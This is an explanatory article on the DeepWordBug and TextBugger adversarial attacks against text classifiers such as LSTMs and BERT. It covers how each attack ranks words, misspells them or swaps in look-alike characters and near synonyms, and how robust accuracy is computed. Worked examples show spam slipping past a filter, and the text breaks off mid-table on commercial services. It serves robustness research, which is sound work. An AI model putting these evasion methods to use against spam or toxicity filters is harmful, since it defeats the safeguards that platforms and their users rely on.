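# DeepWordBug and TextBugger as tests of defended text classifiers: what empirical robust accuracy measures and where it fails

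## Text classifiers, small changes and the accuracy that survives them

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort news stories by topic or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which also return a percentage confidence for each possible label. Their accuracy is high on ordinary text but can fall a long way when somebody rewrites the text to cause an error. DeepWordBug (2018) automates this rewriting by misspelling words, and TextBugger (2018–2019) does so by misspelling or replacing them. Researchers who propose a defence often run one or both programs against the defended classifier and report how many texts still get the right label.

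*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library of such attacks, gives an example. A sentiment classifier based on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When an attack called TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled the new sentence negative with 100% confidence.

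The second sentence is an adversarial example: an altered text that gets a different label although a reader finds the same meaning in it. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put this as two conditions. With F for the classifier, X for the original text and X_adv for the altered one,

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a score for how similar two texts are and ε is the lowest score the researcher will accept. Checking whether the label has changed takes one run of the classifier. The similarity score is the hard part, because it stands in for a human judgement. Jin and colleagues want people to give the altered text its old label, to find the old meaning in it, and to find it natural and grammatical.

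### Why "small" is harder to define for words than for pixels

Adversarial examples came to text from image recognition, where they are much easier to define. An image is a list of numbers, so an attacker can add a little to each, x' = x + Δx, and a bound on the size of Δx keeps the change too small for the eye to notice. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), who introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, explain why this approach doesn't carry over to text. Words are symbols, so an attacker can't add 0.01 to "perfect", and text has no agreed measure of difference to bound.

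Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) also observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different images can look identical, but two different texts cannot. They replace the single bound with four kinds of constraint and illustrate each with a violation, using Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" is ungrammatical. A version with "5umm3r's" and a badly garbled "compare" differs in too many characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader may suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. A plagiarist needs correct grammar, whereas people who download a pirated document may know that someone has altered it and not care.

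In practice, attacks aim for one of two kinds of similarity to the original text, which TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* calls visual and semantic. DeepWordBug aims for visual similarity, meaning that the altered text looks almost like the original. TextFooler aims for semantic similarity, and TextBugger mixes the two.

Automatic checks miss many changes in meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28, below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that they propose. In one case, the attack changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that switches from positive to negative on that sentence is arguably correct. When Morris and colleagues tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, the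 attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. Newer attacks also change the meaning. In tests of five word-replacement attacks reported in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), volunteers gave the altered versions of short film reviews their original label only 63 to 70% of the time.

### Three percentages and the arithmetic between them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of those correctly labeled texts that an attack causes the classifier to mislabel. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after a specific attack. Some papers call it accuracy under attack or after-attack accuracy.

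The denominators differ. An attack skips any text that the classifier already gets wrong, since there is nothing to gain from it, so the success rate counts only the texts that were right to begin with. Robust accuracy counts everything. It follows that

empirical robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

TextAttack's documentation includes a run of DeepWordBug against an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word, on 200 sentences from film reviews. The LSTM labelled 157 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. DeepWordBug attacked those 157 and succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 correct labels out of 200, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%.

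The same calculation nearly works for a stronger model. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared defences on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics. Their undefended BERT classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.5%, and TextFooler's success rate against it was 79.6%. Multiplying 0.945 by 0.204, the share of attacks that failed, gives a robust accuracy of 19.3%, whereas they report 19.1%. The figures differ because they measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attacks on 1,000 texts drawn at random from it. Dividing 19.1% by 0.204 gives 93.6%, so BERT presumably did slightly worse on that sample. For TextBugger, the success rate was 75.0%, so the calculation gives 23.6%, and they report 23.5%.

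The formula fails if the success rate has a different denominator, and published definitions vary. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) divides successes by the total number of adversarial samples generated, which need not equal the number of initially correct texts. Dividing DeepWordBug's 128 successes by all 200 sentences would give a success rate of 64%, and the formula would then give a robust accuracy of 28%, nearly twice the true figure.

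A robust accuracy figure also means little without the attack budget, which limits what the attack may do. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on AG News with no cap on the number of words changed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, and the attack changed 22% of the words on average. Li and colleagues got their 19.1% with a cap of 30% of the words, a minimum similarity score and a limit on the number of queries to the classifier. The two groups trained separate copies of BERT, so the budget may not account for the whole gap, but neither figure alone establishes how robust BERT is on AG News.

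Papers on some defences also report certified accuracy, the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no allowed change of a given size alters the label. It is calculated from the classifier without running an attack.

### What the attacker can observe

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, know and query. Researchers distinguish three main levels of access by what the attacker knows, and the sentence about the actor can illustrate all three.

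An attacker with white-box access has the model, including its parameters. They can compute the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. This lets them find that "perfect" matters most without trying any alternatives.

In a score-based attack, the attacker submits texts and gets back labels with confidences, but has no access to the classifier's internals. Suppose that deleting "perfect" lowers the confidence in "positive" from 99% to 60%, while deleting "actor" lowers it only to 98%. The attacker then knows to work on "perfect". Ordering all the words of a text by how much the confidence falls when each is removed or replaced is called word importance ranking. DeepWordBug relies on such a ranking, and so does TextBugger in the form that defence papers usually run.

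A decision-based attack sees only the predicted label. If the classifier returns "positive" whether the attacker removes "perfect" or "actor", the attacker learns almost nothing about which word matters more. *Learning to Attack* (2020) adds a fourth class, blind attacks, which use no information about the target and rarely work well.

How much access an attacker realistically has depends on the service. *TextDecepter* (2020) notes that the commercial language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft return confidence scores, whereas a social media platform that filters toxic posts shows its users none. An attacker on the platform would need a decision-based method.

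An attack with less information can still have a higher success rate. Guo and colleagues gave every attack the same 50 queries per text against BERT on short film reviews. TextBugger, which had access to confidences, succeeded on about 33% of the texts and changed about 10% of the words in them. The decision-based attacks, which see only the predicted label, succeeded on about 91%. They replace words at random until the label flips and then try to reduce the changes, and their final texts differed from the originals in 14 to 31% of the words. Comparing success rates alone would make TextBugger look far weaker than it is at a fixed number of changed words.

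### Counting the changes

Edit distance, one of two distance measures that recur in these papers, is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence in which "heart" becomes "herat". Swapping two neighbouring letters takes two substitutions, so the edit distance is 2.

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different words. "Perfect performance by the actor" and "Spotless performance by the actor" differ at one position, so their Hamming distance is 1. Dividing by the length gives the share of words changed, which is 20% here. Many papers state their budgets as this share.

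The measures can give very different results. Changing "heart" to "herat" and changing "perfect" to "spotless" each count as one changed word, but the edit distance is 2 for the first and 6 for the second. A limit on edit distance therefore suits an attack that makes typos, and a limit on changed words suits one that substitutes synonyms. Hamming distance is undefined once an attack adds or removes a word.

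### The recurring datasets

Three English text datasets appear repeatedly. The average lengths below come from *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Dataset | What the classifier labels | Labels | Average length | One changed word, as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 2 | 20 words | 5% |
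| AG News | Topic of a news item | 4 | 43 words | 2.3% |
| IMDB | Sentiment of whole film reviews | 2 | 215 words | 0.5% |

Other papers give different lengths. For IMDB, Li and colleagues report an average of 208 words, while *RTD-Guard* (2026) reports a median of 161. The gap suggests that a minority of reviews are very long. For AG News the median is 44, so the choice of measure hardly matters there. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give an oddly low length of 8 words for SST-2, probably because its training portion contains many short phrases cut out of the sentences, which pull the average down. They also found some entries too short to attack within their limit on changed words, so they sampled only sentences of more than ten tokens (words or pieces of words).

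Text length also affects the results. Li and colleagues let attacks change up to 30% of the words on AG News and only 10% on IMDB, but BERT's robust accuracy under TextBugger was still lower on IMDB, at 5.3% compared with 23.5% on AG News. Because IMDB reviews are longer, these limits allow changes to about 21 words in an average review and 13 in an average news item. Li and colleagues suggest that longer text also gives the attack more combinations to search.

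### Three kinds of defence

Goyal and colleagues sort most defences into three families, and the most relevant examples here are spelling correction, adversarial training and randomized smoothing. Spelling correction changes "herat" to "heart" before the text reaches the classifier, but it does not help against "spotless", which is spelled correctly. Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. When Morris and colleagues did this with DeepWordBug for an LSTM on SST-2, the longer of two training runs raised robust accuracy against the same attack from 23.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.3% to 73.2%. Randomized smoothing uses an ordinary model, called the base classifier, to label many randomly altered copies of a text, for instance with some of the words hidden, and returns the most frequent label. Because the defender chooses how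 the copies vary, the defender can calculate how far a limited number of changed words could shift the vote, and so obtain a certified accuracy.

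## How DeepWordBug chooses and misspells words

DeepWordBug is a score-based attack that ranks every word by how much the classifier's output depends on it, then misspells the highest-ranked words until it reaches a fixed limit on character edits.

### Four ways to score a word

A text is a sequence of words x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and F is the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the unaltered text. DeepWordBug has no access to the gradient, so it changes the text and measures how F changes. Gao and colleagues propose four such measurements.

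The Replace-1 Score exchanges one word for a placeholder that means "unknown word":

R1S(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

Using the same placeholder every time makes the scores comparable, and it spares the attacker from trying every possible replacement.

The Temporal Head Score suits networks that read a text in order. It is the change in confidence when the classifier gets one more word:

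THS(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This ignores everything that comes after word i. The Temporal Tail Score ignores everything before it, and compares the rest of the text with and without the word:

TTS(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

The Combined Score adds the two, with a weight λ that the attacker chooses:

CS(xᵢ) = THS(xᵢ) + λ · TTS(xᵢ)

Take the sentence "The film is never boring", and suppose that a classifier labels it positive with a confidence of 0.96. The attacker submits altered and shortened versions and gets back these invented confidences in "positive", with 0.50 for an empty text:

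| Word | Word replaced by "unknown" | Text up to and including the word | Text from the word onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| is | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| never | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| boring | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

For "never", the Replace-1 Score is 0.96 − 0.08 = 0.88. The Temporal Head Score is 0.38 − 0.56 = −0.18, and the Temporal Tail Score is 0.92 − 0.06 = 0.86. Doing the same for every word, with λ = 1, gives:

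| Word | Replace-1 | Temporal Head | Temporal Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| never | 0.88 | −0.18 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| boring | 0.41 | 0.58 | −0.44 | 0.14 |

The head score picks the wrong word, "boring". "The film is never" sounds like the start of a complaint, so adding "never" lowers the classifier's confidence that the sentence is positive, and adding "boring" raises it. The tail score picks "never" because it compares "never boring", which is praise, with "boring" alone, which is not. Replace-1 and the Combined Score also put "never" first.

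All four scores need a number of queries proportional to the text's length, n. Replace-1 takes n + 1 queries, and the Combined Score takes about 2n because it needs both the beginnings and the endings of the text. Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network, which reads word by word, can produce all the head scores in a single pass. Only someone who runs the model can do this, so an attacker using an online service would have to submit each beginning separately.

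### Four ways to misspell it

Once the words are in order, DeepWordBug applies one of four small edits. The right-hand examples come from Gao and colleagues.

| Edit | "never" | "Computer" | Cost in edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | nevre | Comptuer | 2 |
| Substitute a random letter | nexer | Computnr | 1 |
| Delete a random letter | nver | Compter | 1 |
| Insert a random letter | nevher | Comnputer | 1 |

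A random edit can produce another real word, and this is somewhat more likely than Gao and colleagues suggest. They consider it very unlikely because there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters (26⁷) and a classifier's dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. But a misspelling is always close to a real word, and real words, especially short ones, tend to be close to other real words. For example, deleting the first letter of "never" leaves "ever", which is in any dictionary and reverses the meaning of the sentence.

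### Why misspelling a word amounted to deleting it

The word-level classifiers of 2018 used a dictionary that gave each word its own vector, a list of numbers that the network processed in place of the word. All words outside the dictionary shared one vector, the "unknown" token. The misspellings "nevre", "nexer" and "nver" were therefore identical inputs, and "The film is nevre boring" became "The film is [unknown] boring", though a person would still read the misspelled word as "never".

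So against a word-level model, the Replace-1 Score measures the effect of the first misspelling exactly. In the example, the attacker knows that misspelling "never" will bring the confidence down to 0.08, whichever edit is used. Later misspellings are less predictable because their effects interact.

Two further tests by Gao and colleagues fit this account. In the first, the choice of edit made little difference, except that swaps did worse than the others under the same limit because each swap uses up twice as much of that limit. In the second, they trained four networks with dictionaries of 5,000 to 20,000 words, and the attack worked about equally well on all of them.

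However, the unknown token can itself carry information. In the Enron dataset of spam and legitimate emails, about 70% of the unknown words are in spam. A network trained on these emails learns to treat unknown words as a sign of spam, so misspelling words in any email makes the network more likely to classify it as spam. Gao and colleagues conclude that the attack is better at making legitimate email look like spam than at making spam look legitimate, which would be more useful to a spammer.

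DeepWordBug can help spam evade a classifier. In one published example, changing "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands" in a spam email offering to refinance a loan lowered the network's confidence in "spam" from 100% to 14%. In another, the attack misspelled 14 words, including "to" and "the", in a business email about a gas pipeline system, and the network's confidence in "spam" rose from 0% to 100%.

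Gao and colleagues also attacked a character-level classifier, which has no dictionary and processes text letter by letter. Researchers often use such models because they expect them to cope with misspellings. Here DeepWordBug scores individual characters and replaces the most important ones with spaces. When "could" and "reform" became "co ld" and "ref rm" in a news item on a trial in Saudi Arabia, the classifier's prediction changed from "World" with 82% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 81%. Unknown words can't explain this result, so the network must have depended on particular letters in some other way. Scoring also takes more computation, because n is now the number of characters.

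### Spending the budget without checking

The published algorithm takes a text, a scoring function, a type of edit and a limit ε on the edit distance. It scores the words and sorts them from highest to lowest. It then misspells them in that order for as long as the total edit distance is below ε, and returns the text. It doesn't check whether the classifier's label has changed, so it queries the classifier only to score words.

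This can waste edits and even undo a success. Suppose the attacker uses substitution on "The film is never boring" with a limit of 2. The first edit gives "The film is nexer boring" and lowers the network's confidence in "positive" to 0.08, so the attack has succeeded. But the attacker has used only 1 of the 2 allowed edits, so the algorithm goes on to misspell "boring" too. The network now receives "The film is [unknown] [unknown]", which contains almost no information about sentiment, and might return 0.53 for "positive". In that case the final text gets its original label, and the attack counts as a failure.

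The version of DeepWordBug in the TextAttack library works differently. It ranks the words by replacing each in turn with an unknown-word marker, which amounts to the Replace-1 Score. It then tries all four edits on each word and keeps the best result. It doesn't edit the same word twice, and it leaves very common words alone, so it could not have misspelled the "to" and "the" in the business email. According to TextAttack's documentation, the search continues "until goal is reached or search is exhausted". On the example sentence it would stop after "never".

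The attack is stronger when it checks the classifier's output after each edited word instead of only at the end. With the same edits in the same order, it succeeds whenever the end-only version does, because it also tests the final text, and it catches any success that a later edit would have undone. Checking after each word requires more queries. For a text of n words, ranking takes about n queries and trying four edits on every word takes up to 4n more, so the total is still proportional to the length of the text. A 43-word news item takes at most about 216 queries.

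Both versions limit the edit distance to 30. By default, TextAttack measures this distance between the altered text and the original, so the limit applies to the whole text rather than to each word. For a substitution, TextAttack tries one random letter in one random position by default, so two runs on the same text can produce different results.

### The 2018 experiments

The attack first appeared at a security workshop, with results on two datasets. *Blackbox Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences*, a page by QData, the research group behind the attack, reports that accuracy fell from 99% to around 40% on the Enron emails and from 87% to about 26% on IMDB. In the extended paper, Gao and colleagues dropped IMDB and tested the attack on eight datasets: AG News, the Enron emails, two sets each of Amazon and Yelp reviews, encyclopedia entries from DBPedia, and questions from Yahoo! Answers.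 The datasets had between 2 and 14 labels each.

Gao and colleagues attacked a word-level LSTM that reads the text in both directions and a character-level convolutional network (CNN) that slides small filters over the sequence of letters. They considered both models close to the best available at the time. Clean accuracy was between 61% and 99%, depending mostly on how hard the dataset was. The main experiment allowed an edit distance of 30. With substitutions, the attack could therefore misspell up to 30 words in the LSTM's input, which is most of an average AG News item.

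On AG News, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3% when DeepWordBug ranked words by the Temporal Tail Score, but only to 89.3% when it misspelled randomly chosen words. This suggests that nearly all the damage came from choosing the right words. However, 89.3% is strangely high. Thirty random misspellings would leave the LSTM unable to recognize most words in a 40-word news item, which should lower accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points. If the random version altered fewer words than the ranked version, the comparison overstates the ranking's contribution.

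To compare datasets, Gao and colleagues divide each fall in accuracy by the clean accuracy. A drop from 90.5% to 21.3% is 69.2 percentage points, or a relative fall of 76.5%. By the formula that links clean accuracy, robust accuracy and success rate, this is also the attack success rate, provided that no misspelling accidentally corrects a wrong label. The averages over the eight datasets were:

| How the attack chose what to edit | Mean relative fall, word-level LSTM | Mean relative fall, character-level CNN |
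|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Temporal Head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal Tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |
| Replace-1 | 63.0% | 48.6% |

The paper's abstract reports average falls in accuracy of 68% for the LSTM and 48% for the CNN. Each figure comes from the scoring function that worked best on that model, and that function differed between the two. An attacker who had to choose one function in advance would have done well with Replace-1, which produced falls of 63% and 49%. The Temporal Head Score was no better than chance on the CNN, perhaps because Gao and colleagues designed it for networks that read in sequence, and because the effect of adding one letter to an unfinished text is a poor guide to that letter's importance in the whole text.

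DeepWordBug also usually did better than a white-box baseline that used gradients to choose which words to edit. On the CNN, the gradient method produced a mean relative fall in accuracy of 22.1%, less than half that of Replace-1. On Yelp reviews with two labels, the LSTM's accuracy was 88.4% under the gradient method and 34.5% under DeepWordBug with the Temporal Tail Score. The exception was the CNN on the Enron emails, where the gradient method reduced accuracy to 69.0% and DeepWordBug's best scoring function reduced it to 75.4%. Gao and colleagues suspect that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. It describes the model's response to a tiny change, but replacing a word with the unknown token is a large change.

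The 34.5% accuracy on Yelp shows that the edits pushed the classifier toward the wrong label. If misspelling only removed information, the accuracy of a classifier with two equally common labels would drop to about 50%, the level of guessing. The LSTM assigned the wrong label with a confidence above 0.9 to about 90% of the Enron emails that fooled it, so a service that rejected low-confidence answers would have caught few of them.

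Gao and colleagues also tried an autocorrector and adversarial training as defences. They cited research on how people read jumbled letters, but otherwise left readers to judge whether a text with thirty misspellings is still readable.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who can't query the target might still run DeepWordBug on a substitute model and send the resulting texts to the target. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained four LSTMs. Two read the text in one direction and two in both. Within each pair, one started from random word vectors and the other from GloVe, a published set of vectors. They generated altered texts against one network, using the Combined Score and an edit distance of 30, and gave them to the others. The target's accuracy fell from about 90% to between 20% and 50%.

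All four networks were word-level LSTMs trained for the same task, so a misspelling unknown to one was probably unknown to the others. The test shows that they depended on largely the same words, but not whether the texts would also fool a character-level model or one that handles unfamiliar words differently.

### One name for several attacks

QData, the research group behind DeepWordBug, has added a fifth edit to its code that is not in the paper. This edit replaces a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, and the group calls it the best performing. A Cyrillic "о" in "boring", for example, makes the word unknown to the classifier, but a reader sees no misspelling. By default, the code attacks a random sample of 2,560 texts. The group now refers users to TextAttack, which Morris and colleagues still maintain. In the August 2026 release, they describe its version of DeepWordBug as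 a "Greedy replace-1 scoring and multi-transformation character-swap attack".

OpenAttack, another library of text attacks, has a third version, and the defaults differ in almost every respect:

| Version | Ranking | Edit | Limit | When it checks the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Any of the four scores | One type, chosen beforehand | Edit distance of 30 in the main experiment | Never |
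| TextAttack | Replace-1 | Best of four misspellings | Edit distance of 30 | During the search, stopping at the first success |
| OpenAttack | Replace-1 | Look-alike letter | 5 words | Once, at the end |

OpenAttack also lets users select the other three scores, but its code appears to handle them incorrectly. It always attacks the lowest-scoring word first. This is correct for its version of Replace-1, which records the confidence remaining after a word is removed, but with the other scores it means attacking the least important words first. A paper that reports robust accuracy "under DeepWordBug" should therefore also name the implementation, since a budget of five look-alike letters is much smaller than one of thirty edits.

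When Morris and colleagues ran the TextAttack version against an LSTM on AG News, it succeeded on 83.4% of the texts. They compared this with 72.5% for the original, which appears to be the relative drop in accuracy with the Combined Score. The two groups attacked different LSTMs, so the implementation may not explain the whole gap. But the TextAttack version also changed only 19.4% of the words, about eight in an average text, as one would expect from an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds.

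They ran it against BERT too:

| Dataset | Success rate, LSTM | Words changed, LSTM | Success rate, BERT | Words changed, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 82.6% | 17.1% | 81.3% | 18.9% |
| AG News | 83.4% | 19.4% | 60.7% | 25.1% |
| IMDB | 97.6% | 5.2% | 80.9% | 5.3% |

The IMDB figures are the least precise because they come from 100 reviews, while the others come from 1,000 texts each. BERT withstood the attack better than the LSTM on AG News and IMDB, but the two were almost equal on SST-2. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into fragments in its vocabulary and rarely has to treat it as unknown, so the unknown-word explanation would predict less damage to BERT than the attack caused.

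## How TextBugger combines misspellings with word replacement

TextBugger works down a list of important words, as DeepWordBug does, but it tries several changes on each word, keeps the most damaging one and then checks whether the label has flipped. One of those changes replaces the word with a different, correctly spelled word. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, designed the attack for use against commercial language services, which limit free queries. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared defences on AG News.)

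TextBugger has a white-box version for attackers who have the model itself and a black-box version for attackers who can only submit texts and see the model's confidence scores. The two versions use different methods to choose which words to change, but they make the same kinds of changes.

### The white-box version: ranking words by the gradient

For a text of N words and a classifier with K labels, the gradients of all the confidences form a table of N × K partial derivatives, the Jacobian matrix:

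J(x) = [∂Fⱼ(x) / ∂xᵢ], for i = 1, …, N and j = 1, …, K

Here Fⱼ is the confidence in label j. The ranking needs only the derivatives for the current label, y, so the importance of word i is

C(xᵢ) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂xᵢ

The attack sorts the words from highest score to lowest. The formula treats each word as a single quantity, but Li and colleagues represented each word by 300 numbers. The formula doesn't specify how to combine the 300 derivatives into one score.

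The white-box version of TextBugger uses the gradient only to rank the words. To choose a change, it runs the classifier on each candidate text and compares the confidences. This partly avoids the weakness that Gao and colleagues suspected in their gradient baseline. TextBugger may still rank the words poorly, but it measures the effect of each change.

### The black-box version: sentences first, then words

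Li and colleagues reason that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few carry the opinion. The black-box version therefore splits the text into sentences and submits each one alone. A sentence's score is the classifier's confidence in the label of the whole text:

C(sᵢ) = F_y(sᵢ)

The attack discards every sentence that gets a different label from the whole text and sorts the rest by score. It then takes the top sentence and scores each word by deleting it:

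C(wⱼ) = F_y(w₁, …, wₘ) − F_y(w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁, …, wₘ)

This score works like DeepWordBug's Replace-1 Score, except that it deletes the word instead of replacing it with a placeholder. Deleting "never" from "The film is never boring" leaves "The film is boring", a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, whereas a placeholder would show that a word is missing.

Ranking sentences first can save many queries. Replace-1 needs about 215 queries to rank the words of an average IMDB review. If that review has 11 sentences of about 20 words, TextBugger needs 11 queries to rank the sentences and about 20 to rank the words of the top-ranked one. It scores the words of another sentence only if changing that one wasn't enough. Li and colleagues describe the number of queries as "sub-linear to the text length". This overstates the savings, because longer texts have more sentences to submit, and an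 attack that keeps failing may end up scoring nearly every word.

TextBugger also goes through every word of the top-ranked sentence, including "the", before it moves to the next sentence, even if the next sentence contains a far more important word. And if a classifier labels a review negative as a whole but labels each of its sentences positive when read alone, the attack has no sentences to modify.

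### The five changes

For each word it reaches, TextBugger generates these candidates:

| Change | Which words | "awful" | "foolish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | Shorter than 6 characters | aw ful | Too long |
| Delete a letter, but not the first or last | Any with an inner letter | awfl | folish |
| Swap two neighbouring letters, but not the first or last | Longer than 4 letters | afwul | fooilsh |
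| Replace a character with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard | Any | awfu1 | fo0lish |
| Replace the word with one of its five nearest words in a vector space | Any with a vector | dreadful | silly |

Only words of exactly five letters, such as "awful", can undergo all five changes. TextBugger limits space insertion to short words because a long word might split into two real words. However, Li and colleagues illustrate the insertion with "foolish", "awfully" and "cliches", which all have seven letters, so they may not have applied the limit consistently.

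The four misspellings, like DeepWordBug's, are meant to turn a word into an unknown one. A replacement word, by contrast, is in the dictionary and has its own vector. TextBugger looks for replacements among GloVe vectors, which place words used in similar contexts close together.

Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts too. Li and colleagues noticed that "better" was a near neighbour of "worst" in word2vec, another set of word vectors, and chose GloVe to avoid such pairs. But GloVe is also built from the contexts in which words appear, so it probably has the same weakness to some degree. This matters because TextBugger picks the change that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and an opposite would lower it more than a synonym would.

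The selection rule is simple. The attack puts each candidate bₖ into the current text x, runs the classifier and calculates

score(k) = F_y(x) − F_y(x with bₖ)

TextBugger keeps the candidate with the highest score. The published algorithm does this even if every candidate raises the classifier's confidence in the original label, in which case the change makes the attack harder.

### When the attack stops

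After each change, TextBugger compares the altered text with the original. It converts both into vectors, p and q, with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network trained to represent the meaning of sentences, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

S(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If it has fallen to 0.8 or below, the attack stops and counts as a failure. Otherwise, the attack checks the label, and either succeeds if the label has changed or moves on to the next word. Because the similarity check comes first, a text that flips the label at a similarity of 0.79 still counts as a failure.

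TextBugger does not go back to try a milder change when the one it picked lowers the similarity too far. If "aw ful" reduces the classifier's confidence most but lowers the similarity to 0.79, TextBugger picks it and then stops, even though "awfl" would have kept the similarity at 0.85.

Li and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.8 as a compromise between the quality of the altered texts and the strength of the attack. The threshold rarely limited the attack on long reviews. In the white-box tests on IMDB, almost 90% of the altered texts had a similarity of at least 0.9. The threshold should matter more on short texts, where each changed word is a larger part of the text.

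### One review through the loop

Suppose a word-level classifier labels this review negative with a confidence of 0.94: "We saw it on Friday. The plot is awful and the jokes are weak. The music was lovely." All the confidences and similarities in this example are invented.

The attacker submits the three sentences separately. The classifier's confidence in "negative" is 0.45 for the first, 0.98 for the second and 0.04 for the third. With two labels, a confidence below 0.50 means the classifier predicts "positive", so the attack drops the first and third sentences and works on the second.

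Next, the attacker deletes each of its nine words in turn from the review. Without "awful" the confidence is 0.70, so that word scores 0.24. Without "weak" it is 0.81, a score of 0.13. None of the other seven words scores more than 0.02. The attack therefore starts with "awful" and then, if necessary, moves to "weak":

| Change | "awful" | Confidence in "negative" | "weak", after "aw ful" | Confidence in "negative" |
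|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | aw ful | 0.62 | wea k | 0.41 |
| Delete a letter | awfl | 0.69 | wek | 0.44 |
| Swap letters | afwul | 0.69 | Too short | – |
| Look-alike character | awfu1 | 0.69 | we@k | 0.44 |
| Best of five near words | dreadful | 0.91 | poor | 0.60 |

The misspellings "awfl", "afwul" and "awfu1" give the same result because none of them is in the classifier's vocabulary. Replacing "awful" with "dreadful" barely helps the attack, since the classifier has learned that "dreadful" is negative. Splitting the word into "aw ful" is the most effective change here because "aw" is itself a word and often appears in fond remarks.

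TextBugger keeps "aw ful". The similarity is 0.94, above the threshold, but the label is still negative, so the attack goes on to "weak". Changing it to "wea k" lowers the confidence in "negative" to 0.41, with a similarity of 0.89. The label is now positive, and the attack stops with "The plot is aw ful and the jokes are wea k."

If the attack tests all five near words, it uses 30 queries: one for the original review, three for the sentences, nine for the deletions and 17 for the candidates. It changes 2 of the review's 18 words.

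### Results with access to the model

Li and colleagues tested the white-box version on three classifiers of their own. One used logistic regression, a simple linear method, and the others were a CNN and an LSTM. The texts came from IMDB and from a set of 10,662 short extracts from film reviews, averaging 32 words each.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Success rate, IMDB | Words changed, IMDB | Success rate, short extracts | Words changed, short extracts |
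|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.1% | 95.2% | 4.9% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| CNN | 89.4% | 90.5% | 4.2% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| LSTM | 90.7% | 86.7% | 6.9% | 80.2% | 10.2% |

These figures correspond to robust accuracies of about 4%, 8% and 12% on IMDB. The attack changed 9 to 15 words in an average review. The figures for the short extracts are less certain, because elsewhere in the paper the success rates are 82.1% for the CNN and 88.2% for the LSTM, which reverses their order.

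Changing a random 10% of the words succeeded on less than 3% of the texts, so the choice of words mattered a great deal, as it did for DeepWordBug. Li and colleagues also adapted two attacks from image recognition, which use the gradient to shift the word vectors and then replace each shifted vector with the nearest real word. These succeeded on 24 to 41% of the texts. A shift that fools the classifier may lose its effect when the shifted vector is replaced with a real word.

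### Results against commercial services

The black-box tests covered ten sentiment classifiers. Nine were online services, and fastText was a ready-made model from Facebook. DeepWordBug, the comparison, changed a flat 10% of the words. The results on IMDB were:

| Target | Clean accuracy | DeepWordBug's success rate | TextBugger's success rate | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
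| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
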